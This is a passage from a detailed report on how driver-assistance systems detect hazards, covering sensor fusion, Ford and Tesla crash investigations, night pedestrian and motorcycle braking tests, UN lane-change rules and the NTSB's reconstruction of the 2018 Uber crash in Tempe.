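If the radar detects an object and the camera doesn't, the odds of a hazard change by a factor of 18 × 0.051, or about 0.92. They fall slightly because the camera's failure to detect anything cancels out the radar's detection. This reasoning is correct if the camera catches 95% of hazards. But on a dark road it might catch only half. Its failure to detect anything would then multiply the odds by about 0.51, and the combined evidence would raise them about ninefold. The software therefore also needs a good estimate of how well the camera can detect hazards at that moment, because the same sensor readings could justify either ignoring the object or braking for it.

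The assumption of independence is also too generous. Imagine that in 2% of encounters something defeats both sensors at once, such as a lorry that blocks the view until the last second, or slush covering both the windscreen and the bumper. Keep the overall miss rates at 5% and 10%. In the remaining 98% of encounters the camera must then miss about 3.1% and the radar about 8.2%, so the share of hazards that gets past both is

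0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031 × 0.082 ≈ 2.2%

That is more than four times the 0.5% that independence predicted, although neither sensor has become any worse. Nearly all of it comes from the shared 2%, so making either sensor better in ordinary conditions would hardly help. If the radar missed everything that the camera missed, the figure would be 5%, and for catching hazards the radar would add nothing. (The car that requires both sensors does a little better than before, missing 12.8%, because more of the misses now coincide.)

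Repeated observations have the same weakness. If a bridge resembles a lorry in one camera frame, the cause is probably still there in the next nine, so the ten frames aren't independent evidence.

### Stopped vehicles at motorway speed

Ford's decision that the Mach-E's cruise control should not slow for a vehicle it has only detected as stationary when the Mach-E is travelling above 65 mph is an extreme case of this trade-off. Radar measures closing speed very well, which makes it easy to separate a moving car from its background. A stopped car approaches at the same speed as the signs, barriers and bridges around it, so closing speed can't distinguish it from them. Distance makes the problem worse because a lane 3.5 metres wide spans only about 1.3 degrees at 150 metres, and a small error in direction is enough to make a roadside sign appear to be in the car's path.

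Cruise control also has to decide early whether to brake, because stopping gently from 75 mph, at 3 metres per second squared, takes nearly 190 metres. Emergency braking can wait until the car is closer to the obstacle, when the sensors provide more information. Ford told the NTSB that it balances missed hazards against false braking much as the rest of the industry does.

The rule applies only to objects that the Ford's sensors haven't detected moving, so it covers a car that broke down before the Ford came within range but not one the sensors tracked slowing to a halt. The cruise control can therefore respond to the back of a traffic jam as it forms, yet ignore a lone stopped vehicle, which a driver is less likely to expect. The rule doesn't apply below 65 mph, but the system must still identify the object as a hazard with enough confidence, and it might not slow for the object during a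 sudden lane change.

In the Philadelphia crash, one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the Ford recorded what its sensors detected over the last two seconds. The camera detected no threat. The fusion software registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, probably from radar alone, but with too little confidence to request emergency braking. A lower threshold would have made little difference by then, because the Ford was about 13 metres away and full braking would have cut its speed of 72 mph by at most 9 mph. To slow it substantially, the software needed a confident detection seconds earlier. The recording is too short to show whether the software had filtered out useful radar echoes before then.

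The Mach-E had done well in official tests of emergency braking. But when Ford built the car, the tests with a stopped vehicle had top speeds of 25 mph in the two American programmes and about 50 mph in Euro NCAP's. IIHS has since raised its test speed to 43 mph. Euro NCAP has added cut-out tests at up to 56 mph, in which the car ahead changes lanes to reveal a vehicle that is still moving. A good score in such tests is very weak evidence that a car will brake for a stationary vehicle on a dark motorway.

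A new US standard, FMVSS 127, is much stricter. It comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, whereas the NTSB can only recommend changes. From September 2029, most new cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight or darkness, and begin emergency braking at up to 90 mph. They will also have to avoid pedestrians at up to about 45 mph.

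A system that detects a stopped car too late to avoid it may still save the people inside by braking, provided its threshold allows it to act. The NTSB calculated that a car able to stop from 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet (45 metres) before the obstacle. If it began braking at the same point from 74 mph, roughly the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to an analysis of US crash data that the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

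### Pedestrians at night

Testers have measured pedestrian detection mostly through automatic emergency braking. IIHS introduced a night test in August 2022. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), four of the first 23 vehicles, including the Mach-E, earned the top rating, and more than half earned only a basic score or no credit.

Automatic emergency braking performance can vary greatly between cars. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark, varying its clothing and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

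When the dummy wore black, there was no street lighting and the headlights were dipped, the Honda did not slow at all and the Mazda cut its speed by only 30%. On main beam, the Honda cut its speed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%, so part of the problem was a lack of light. Street lighting and lighter clothing helped less consistently.

The oddest result was that neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy when it wore reflective strips. The researchers had placed the strips to highlight the movement of a walking body, which people recognise easily. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate, or that the detection software may be unable to cope with changes in how a pedestrian looks at night. A network trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes might well fail to recognise a person from a few bright bands moving in the dark, though the experiment doesn't establish that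 this was the cause.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) ran a newer test on a closed course in California, using a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 models of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) reports that at 25 mph the cars avoided a pedestrian dummy in 60% of night runs. Earlier cars avoided it in none of the night runs when AAA used the same procedure in 2019. When the dummy wore a high-visibility outfit like those of US road workers, the cars avoided it in 95% of daytime runs. At night, the outfit's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

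Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) says cars in AAA's test failed to detect the dummy about 40% of the time. AAA measured how often the cars avoided hitting the dummy, so some may have detected it but braked too late. The improvement since 2019 is large either way, but the test was easy in several respects. The road was straight, flat and dry, the car was going 25 mph, and nothing blocked the view of a single adult crossing at a right angle.

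Crash records show a similar gap between day and night. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that this kind of braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The records cover older cars than those AAA tested, so the newer systems may eventually do better.

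A pedestrian in black on an unlit road is hard for both the camera and the supervising driver to see, so both will tend to miss the same people. A road worker in reflective strips is about as visible to a driver as a person can be at night, so an attentive driver could brake when the car fails to. But the driver would have to realise that the car might not brake for someone so conspicuous, which few people would guess.

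### Tesla's degradation detection

When a camera detects nothing, the road may be empty or the camera may be unable to see. Degradation detection software is meant to distinguish between the two and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months later, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. NHTSA opened an inquiry that October, after identifying four crashes in reduced visibility.

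When the agency closed that first stage on 18 March 2026, it had linked nine crashes to the problem, including the one that killed the pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or dust in the air, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, in which Full Self-Driving also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, says the agency is checking whether six more crashes are related.

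In such a case, the car doesn't detect the hazard and the software that should warn of poor visibility doesn't detect the poor visibility, so the driver gets no warning of either.

Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes found that its update might have affected three of them if it had been installed. It might not have prevented those three, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver can still act on it. The update apparently would have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA said it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also announced "direct photon counting", which it said in April 2025 eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if that claim is right, no processing can recover light that fog or dust stops from reaching the lens.

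NHTSA has moved the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically comes before a recall. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The investigation remains open, and NHTSA has not announced a recall.

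Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asks how often the degradation software was right and wrong, where Tesla set its thresholds, and whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility made the system miss more. It also asks about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason for the update, since drivers learn to ignore alerts that go off too often, but a driver watching the road, as the system requires, can easily overlook a silent yellow message on a screen.

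In the letter, NHTSA also quotes posts in which Tesla said that the system can drive in "whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk said that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these claims would have little reason to take over in fog, whether or not the car alerted them.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't establish a crash rate, and the real number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, which the agency thinks could have led to under-reporting. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the inquiry's public page were either fully redacted or requests by Tesla for redaction. The inquiry gives good reason to doubt that the car will warn a driver when its cameras can't see, but so far it doesn't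 show how often the warning fails to come, or whether drivers steering by hand through the same glare would have crashed less.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reproduces a 2021 post in which Musk defended removing radar. "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR," he wrote, referring to the ratio of useful signal to noise. He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network are the way to a general solution.

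His first argument is better than it may sound. A second sensor can make things worse if the software misjudges how reliable a measurement is or matches it to the wrong object, as with the echo from the parked van. In theory, good software prevents this by giving a poor measurement little weight. If the radar keeps reporting bridges as obstacles, engineers can let the car brake for bridges or make it give the radar less weight. If they reduce that weight enough, the radar may add little besides cost and complexity.

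The comparison with human eyes is weaker because it shows only that vision can be enough for driving, not that a particular camera and computer see as well as a person does. A driver with the sun in their eyes can lower the visor, move their head or slow down because they know they can't see. The NHTSA inquiry is about cars that failed to slow down in response to poor visibility. People also crash in fog and glare, so a system that only matched human drivers would still have many of those crashes.

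Jalopnik argues for radar on this point, saying that a car should use any technology that perceives more than people can, and that fog, glare and dust have little effect on radar or lidar. That is broadly right for radar. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but its laser pulses scatter in thick fog and dust much as visible light does. A second type of sensor can also reveal when the first has stopped working. If the radar tracks a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the software can warn the driver even if it can't determine which sensor is wrong. A car with only cameras has to detect poor images from the camera data alone.

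Some people inside Tesla may have shared the worry. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks is relevant to how well the company understood the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and the title may be misleading. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, says that engineers warned Musk that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that he overruled them. It adds that he later conceded in a private message that combining high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but said that no satisfactory radar was available. If that account is accurate, he objected more to the radars of the time than to radar itself. That objection is weaker now that high-resolution imaging radar has become widespread.

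The crashes and tests don't clearly favor either side. Both Fords had radar and a camera, and neither braked. The Forester, which avoided the dummy in 98% of trials, uses two forward cameras to judge distance, while the Honda and Mazda, which did badly, combine a camera with radar. Tests of three cars at 25 mph prove little about sensors in general, but they show that the number of sensor types is a poor guide to how well a car detects people in the dark. AAA pooled the results of its four cars, so its published averages don't show how the camera-only Model 3 compared with the others. A fair test would compare systems with and without radar, developed with equal software effort, on the same roads in fog, glare and clear weather.

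Supervised cars also benefit from radar for a reason neither Musk nor Jalopnik mentions: the driver and the cameras both rely on sight, so glare or fog can blind them at the same time. Even if the car promptly warns the driver to take over, the driver can't see the stopped car either. Radar is less likely to miss an obstacle at the same moment as the driver, so a radar that seems mediocre on its own could still prevent crashes that a better camera would not, provided the software brakes for what the radar detects.

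## Why motorcycles are missed ahead and in the blind spot

A partially automated car can run into a slower motorcycle ahead or change lanes in front of a faster one approaching from behind. The supervising driver has a much better chance of correcting the first error, because the rider is on the road ahead, where the driver is supposed to be looking. A rider behind the car is visible only in the mirrors or over the driver's shoulder.

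### Detecting a motorcycle ahead

Cars respond less reliably to motorcycles than to other cars, in tests and on the road. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) describes two studies. One used more than 160,000 police-reported crashes in 18 US states to compare cars with and without forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Cars with both functions had 53% fewer rear-end crashes into other passenger vehicles, but only 41% fewer into motorcycles.

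In the other study, IIHS and Canada's transport ministry drove five 2021 and 2022 models towards a range of real vehicles and dummy targets at 31 to 44 mph. The cars warned of a collision in about nine out of ten trials with the standard car target and in about seven out of ten with the two motorcycle targets. All five models had earned the top rating in IIHS's older test, which used only a car target and ran at 12 and 25 mph.

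The reasons for this gap are less certain. David Kidd, who worked on both studies, says motorcycles are harder for cameras and radar to identify, especially at higher speeds, because they are smaller and narrower. That is plausible, but the trials did not separate the effect of size from other differences between motorcycles and cars. The cars also warned less often for a school bus, a fire engine and lorry trailers, all of which are bigger than a car. Engineers may have developed the software mainly around passenger cars, which are the most common vehicles on the road and were the only target in the old test, but this is also conjecture.

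Geometry gives some support to Kidd's explanation. At 100 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about one degree of the camera's view, and a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide less than half a degree. If the camera has 40 pixels per degree (an illustrative figure), the car is about 41 pixels wide and the motorcycle 18. If software judges distance from apparent width, a one-pixel error in that width would misplace the car by about 2.4 metres and the motorcycle by about 5.5.

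Radar can detect an object only if the echo is strong enough, and echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance. If a motorcycle reflected a tenth as much energy as a car, the same radar would detect it at 56% of the distance (the fourth root of one-tenth). A radar that first detected cars at 150 metres would first detect that motorcycle at about 84 metres. A rider close to a lorry may also be hard to separate from the lorry's much stronger echo. However, radar should pick out a moving motorcycle more easily than a stopped car.

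At night, a camera may see little of a motorcycle except its lamps. A car's tail lamps might be 1.4 metres apart, and a motorcycle's pair only 20 centimetres. The motorcycle's lamps at 20 metres would then span the same angle as the car's at 140 metres, so software could mistake a nearby motorcycle for a distant car. A single lamp gives no spacing to measure. The software could still judge distance from the lamps' height and brightness, or from how fast they grow in the image. Neither IIHS study was designed to test this explanation, and no investigation described below has established it as the cause of a crash. If this explanation is right, the driver may make the same mistake, since a person also has only the lamps to judge from.

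An attentive driver should still have more time to react than with the pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Suppose a car at 70 mph is catching up with a motorcycle doing 50 mph. The gap closes at about 9 metres per second, so a rider 90 metres ahead is in view for ten seconds before impact. Braking gently at 3 metres per second squared, the car would slow to the motorcycle's speed while closing only another 13 metres. The car would hit the rider only if the automation failed to detect the motorcycle for several seconds and the driver failed to notice it for nearly as long.

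### Braking tests with motorcycle targets

IIHS added a motorcycle target to its crash prevention test in 2024. An engineer drives the car towards the target at 31, 37 and 43 mph, with the target in the centre of the lane or off to one side. The car earns points for slowing down and for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact, or about 40 metres away at 43 mph. Only the Subaru Forester earned a good rating among the ten small SUVs that IIHS (2024) rated first.

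| Model | Overall rating | Results with the motorcycle target |
|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | Good | Avoided it at 31 and 37 mph; slowed by an average of 30 mph before hitting it at 43 mph |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Stopped or nearly stopped at 31 and 37 mph; slowed inconsistently at 43 mph |
| Ford Escape | Marginal | Avoided it at 31 mph; slowed modestly at higher speeds |
| Chevrolet Equinox | Poor | Barely slowed; warned late or not at all in most trials |

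The CR-V hit a pedestrian dummy in 84% of Kidd and Spivey's night trials, so a car that does reasonably well with one kind of road user may do badly with another.

Ten months later, 22 of 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), up from three of the first ten. The vehicles rated good stopped in time in most of the motorcycle trials. Those rated acceptable all hit the motorcycle target in the 43 mph trials, some while still travelling at more than 25 mph. All seven rated poor hit it even at 31 mph with the target in the centre of the lane, so a rider's habit of keeping to one side can't explain those failures.

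These tests measure emergency braking. A poor result means that the car has a weak backup if the automation misses a motorcycle while the driver is looking elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the automation would hit a rider, because a partially automated car should normally slow for a motorcycle long before emergency braking is needed. Neither group included a Tesla, so the results don't directly show how Teslas perform.

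Euro NCAP began testing cars with motorcycles in 2023. Its *AEB / Lane Support Motorcyclist* lists seven scenarios, chosen to represent the most common European crashes in which a car kills or seriously injures a motorcyclist. They go beyond the rear-end crashes that IIHS tests. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the car may approach a stationary or braking motorcycle, turn across a motorcycle's path, or meet one that is oncoming or overtaking. The test target has a soft body that survives impacts. Its wheels rotate because spinning wheels shift the frequency of a radar echo, which a rigid dummy would not reproduce.

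Euro NCAP's test protocol *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* also allows a real motorcycle in blind-spot tests, provided it is a mid-sized model without a front fairing or windscreen. Euro NCAP's star rating combines these tests with many others, including crash protection, so a car with five stars does not necessarily brake reliably for motorcycles.

### Fatal crashes from 2022 to 2026

Fortune's *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* (2022) describes a batch of deaths that carmakers had reported to NHTSA as possibly involving partial automation. Four of the crashes involved motorcycles, all in the spring and summer of 2022: two in Florida, one in California and one in Utah. The data did not show whether the technology or the driver was at fault. Initial reports can also be wrong about whether automation was involved. The one death in the batch that didn't involve a Tesla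 involved a Ford pickup, which Ford later determined did not have its partial automation system.

Utah's public safety department said the Tesla hit the back of the motorcycle and killed the rider instantly, according to a news report reposted by techyes. The driver stayed at the scene and reported not seeing the motorcycle. The authorities said the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's older and more limited partial automation system. NHTSA added the crash to its list of special investigations, for which it gathers more evidence than police and insurers usually do.

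The best-documented case happened in 2024, about 15 miles northeast of Seattle. A Tesla hit a motorcycle ahead of it, and the 28-year-old rider died under the car. The driver told a state trooper that he had been using Autopilot, though Fortune (2024) identifies the system as Full Self-Driving, and that he had looked at his phone while the car was moving. "The next thing he knew there was a bang," the trooper wrote, and the car lurched forward as it accelerated into the motorcycle. Police arrested the driver on suspicion of vehicular homicide, citing his admission that he had been "putting trust in the machine to drive for him". His own account establishes that he was inattentive, but it is less clear whether the software failed to detect the motorcycle or detected it and accelerated anyway.

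On 23 July 2025, a car and a three-wheeled motorcycle collided at a junction in Moraine, Ohio, killing the 55-year-old rider. Local news reports called the car a sedan and did not mention automation. Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla’s own data confirms* (2026) convincingly matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The filing describes a fatal collision between a 2024 Model X and a motorcycle in Moraine that month, at a time within minutes of the one police gave, and Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash there in July. Tesla gave the car's speed as 49 mph and marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", but redacted which system it was, the software version and the description of what happened.

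The reporting rule covers any crash in which the system was engaged during the 30 seconds before impact, so the filing doesn't establish who was controlling the car when it crashed, or whether anyone could have avoided the crash. A reader commenting on Electrek's article pointed out that the side road ends at a main road with a 50 mph limit, and that if the rider had pulled out in front of the Tesla, the crash was probably unavoidable for a person or a machine. The reader was guessing from a map, and police were still investigating the cause, but stopping distances make the guess reasonable. A car travelling at 49 mph needs about 30 metres to stop with hard braking and no reaction time, and about 52 metres if the driver takes one second to react. If the motorcycle entered the road closer than that, even a fully attentive driver could have done little except swerve.

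Electrek says the Moraine crash fits a pattern in which Teslas on partial automation strike motorcycles. The Utah and Washington crashes are similar, since in both the car hit a motorcycle from behind and the driver had not noticed it. The Moraine crash may be quite different. It happened at a junction and involved a three-wheeler, which is wider than most motorcycles, so narrowness is a less likely explanation. A handful of deaths also can't show that partial automation hits motorcycles more often than human drivers do. According to IIHS, more than 200 motorcyclists a year are killed in rear impacts in the US, and most of the drivers involved were presumably steering by hand. Tesla's share of the reported cases may also look too large because its cars transmit crash data that other makers' cars do not, as CBS News' *11 more people killed in crashes involving automated-tech vehicles* explains.

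### How far back a car must see to change lanes

A car that changes lanes by itself has to detect vehicles coming up behind it. Many cars use corner radars, which are mounted behind the ends of the rear bumper and point backwards and to the side. Tesla uses cameras on the sides and rear. A motorcycle approaching from behind presents a narrow front to these sensors, often with a single headlamp, and may be closing much faster than the cars around it.

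The United Nations writes vehicle rules that Europe and many other countries apply, though the US does not. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) sets a minimum distance for automated lane changes on motorways and similar roads. The car may not start moving into the next lane if an approaching vehicle is closer than

S = (v_rear − v_car) × t_B + (v_rear − v_car)² ÷ (2a) + v_car × t_G

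Here v_rear is the speed of the approaching vehicle and v_car the speed of the car changing lanes. The regulation assumes that the approaching driver starts braking after 0.4 seconds (t_B), slows at 3 metres per second squared (a), and ends up one second behind the car (t_G). The three terms are how much the gap shrinks before the approaching driver brakes, how much it shrinks during braking, and the gap that must be left at the end.

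Take a car at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) and a motorcycle approaching at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second). The motorcycle is closing at 11.1 metres per second, so

S = 11.1 × 0.4 + 11.1² ÷ 6 + 25 × 1 ≈ 4.4 + 20.6 + 25 = 50 metres

Half of that is the final one-second gap, which gives the rider some room for error. A rider who took 1.5 seconds to start braking would end up about 13 metres behind the car instead of 25, which is uncomfortably close but avoids a crash.

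The 2024 text of Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers newer Level 2 systems and sets the same limits in words rather than a formula. The approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, and must always stay at least one second behind. The delay is 0.4 seconds only if the car has detected the approaching vehicle's full width for at least a second while drifting towards the lane line, before starting to cross it. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds, and the required distance in the example rises to 61 metres.

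The distance also grows quickly as the car slows down, because the motorcycle is then closing faster:

| Speed of the car (motorcycle at 130 km/h) | Distance with a 0.4 s delay | Distance with a 1.4 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 110 km/h | 38 m | 43 m |
| 90 km/h | 50 m | 61 m |
| 70 km/h | 72 m | 89 m |

Under Regulation 79, a carmaker must declare how far back its sensors can detect an approaching vehicle, and this range must be at least 55 metres. That minimum is enough for the car in the example with the short delay, when it needs 50 metres, but not with the long delay, when it needs 61. The regulation also sets a minimum speed for changing lanes, below which the car's declared range would be too short. With a range of 55 metres and traffic at 130 km/h, the minimum speed is about 85 km/h. The car may change lanes at a lower speed only if it has detected a vehicle in the next lane within its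 declared range and calculated that the gap is big enough.

The 55 metres has to hold for motorcycles. Testers must check the declared range with a two-wheeler, which the rule's drafters considered the worst case, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Regulation 79 also guards against rear sensors failing unnoticed. The car must be able to detect that dirt, ice or snow has blocked them, and after each start it may not change lanes until it has detected a moving object beyond its declared range at least once.

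When the car detects nothing behind it, Regulation 171 requires it to assume that a vehicle is approaching just beyond sensor range, at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. If the driver has confirmed the lane change, the assumed speed is 10% above the limit, still capped at 130 km/h. The car must normally signal for at least three seconds before crossing the line. In that time the motorcycle in the example gains 33 metres. A rider who was just out of range at 55 metres when the indicator came on would be 22 metres behind when the car was due to cross, so the software has to keep checking and cancel the lane change.

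Neither regulation fully covers a rider going much faster than 130 km/h, which is legal on parts of the German autobahn. Regulation 79 caps the approaching vehicle's speed at 130 km/h in the formula, even if the sensors measure more. If the car is travelling at 90 km/h, a motorcycle approaching at 160 km/h would need to be 96 metres behind it, but the formula still gives 50. The rider would then have to brake at about 4.5 metres per second squared just to avoid hitting the car, with no gap left. The 2024 text of Regulation 171 applies the cap only to vehicles that are out of range, not to those the car has detected.

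Some governments and carmakers have found the distances too long. In a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Germany argued that the formula requires gaps that are rare in some traffic, and asked that carmakers be allowed to use their own formula if it was equally safe. That proposal was superseded, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) records a later amendment that added a tolerance to the rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal to change how Regulation 171 treats approaching vehicles at speeds up to 60 km/h. If the required gap is too long for busy traffic, the car can't change lanes and its driver may well force the change by hand, but a shorter gap gives the rider less time to react.

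### Riders between the lanes

The rules fit lane splitting less well, where a motorcycle rides between two lanes of slow or stationary traffic. Lane splitting is legal in California and common in much of Europe. If traffic is moving at 20 km/h and a motorcycle comes through at 50 km/h, the formula gives a distance of only about 20 metres, which any sensor that meets the 55-metre minimum can easily cover. But the car behind may be just 5 metres back, and can hide the rider from the rear sensors until the motorcycle is almost alongside. A rider who comes into view 10 metres back, closing at 8.3 metres per second, reaches the car in 1.2 seconds.

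Software also has to decide which lane the rider is in. Both regulations protect a vehicle approaching in the lane the car is about to enter, but a rider on the line between two lanes isn't clearly in either. Under Regulation 79, the lane change manoeuvre starts, and the formula applies, when a front tyre touches the lane line. By then the car has already moved towards the line and may have closed the space the rider was using.

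A supervising driver is unlikely to make up for this. Under Regulation 171, the system should tell the driver when to check the mirrors and, where possible, give at least three seconds' notice of a manoeuvre it starts itself. But at these speeds, a rider hidden 25 metres back when the driver checks the mirror can be beside the car three seconds later. The driver would have to look again just before the manoeuvre began, while also watching the traffic ahead.

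## What supervised tests and demonstration drives have shown

On a test drive, the automation handles real traffic while someone sits ready to intervene, so such drives should reveal what it misses. One test drive that ended in a death is unusually well documented. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber prototype hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber wanted the car to eventually drive its test routes unaided, but it then still relied on a safety operator, whose job was much like that of a driver supervising a partially automated car.

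### The Tempe crash

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 44 mph where the limit was 45. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The software then kept changing its label for her:

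| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
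| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a goal typical of objects with that label. For instance, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it usually treated Herzberg as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to detect movement, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, beside the car.

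She was in fact walking across the road. A person on foot can move 1.4 metres sideways in a second, so the positions that the software discarded would probably have shown that she was crossing.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a marked crossing. It could sometimes predict this from a pedestrian's movement if the label stayed the same. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and Uber trained its operators for it.

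### Why the prototype did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, emergency braking was the only option left. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking that hard, which gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the wait began.

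When the wait ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limits that Uber had set. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The one-second wait probably did less harm than the failed predictions before it. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, but had only 1.2 seconds before impact. By rough arithmetic, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph if it had started braking immediately. Uber later removed the wait, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and made the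 software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and the car stopped in time.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber's installation switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo and Uber thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but its results are supported by a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British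 organisation, in which an ordinary XC90 approaching a dummy with a bicycle either avoided it or slowed down substantially.

When Uber resumed testing that December, it had moved its radars to another frequency and was running both systems together.

### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final look began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

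NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and still avoid the crash. They took into account that the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers tend to look along their own lane.

The operator had three weeks of training and had completed this route 73 times with the automation on. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and it banned phones. But it rarely checked the video for compliance, and managers reviewed recordings mostly after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and the real number was probably higher because they checked so rarely. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received an award for her performance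 in the last quarter of 2017.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note anything unusual on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people per car (Fortune, 2019). A second person can also watch the road, and a colleague's presence would discourage most people from watching television on the job.

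The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

As in Google's commuter trial, written rules and a camera did not keep the person at the wheel attentive. After the crash, Uber added live monitoring that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

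### Recent drives in Belgium, the US and Tokyo

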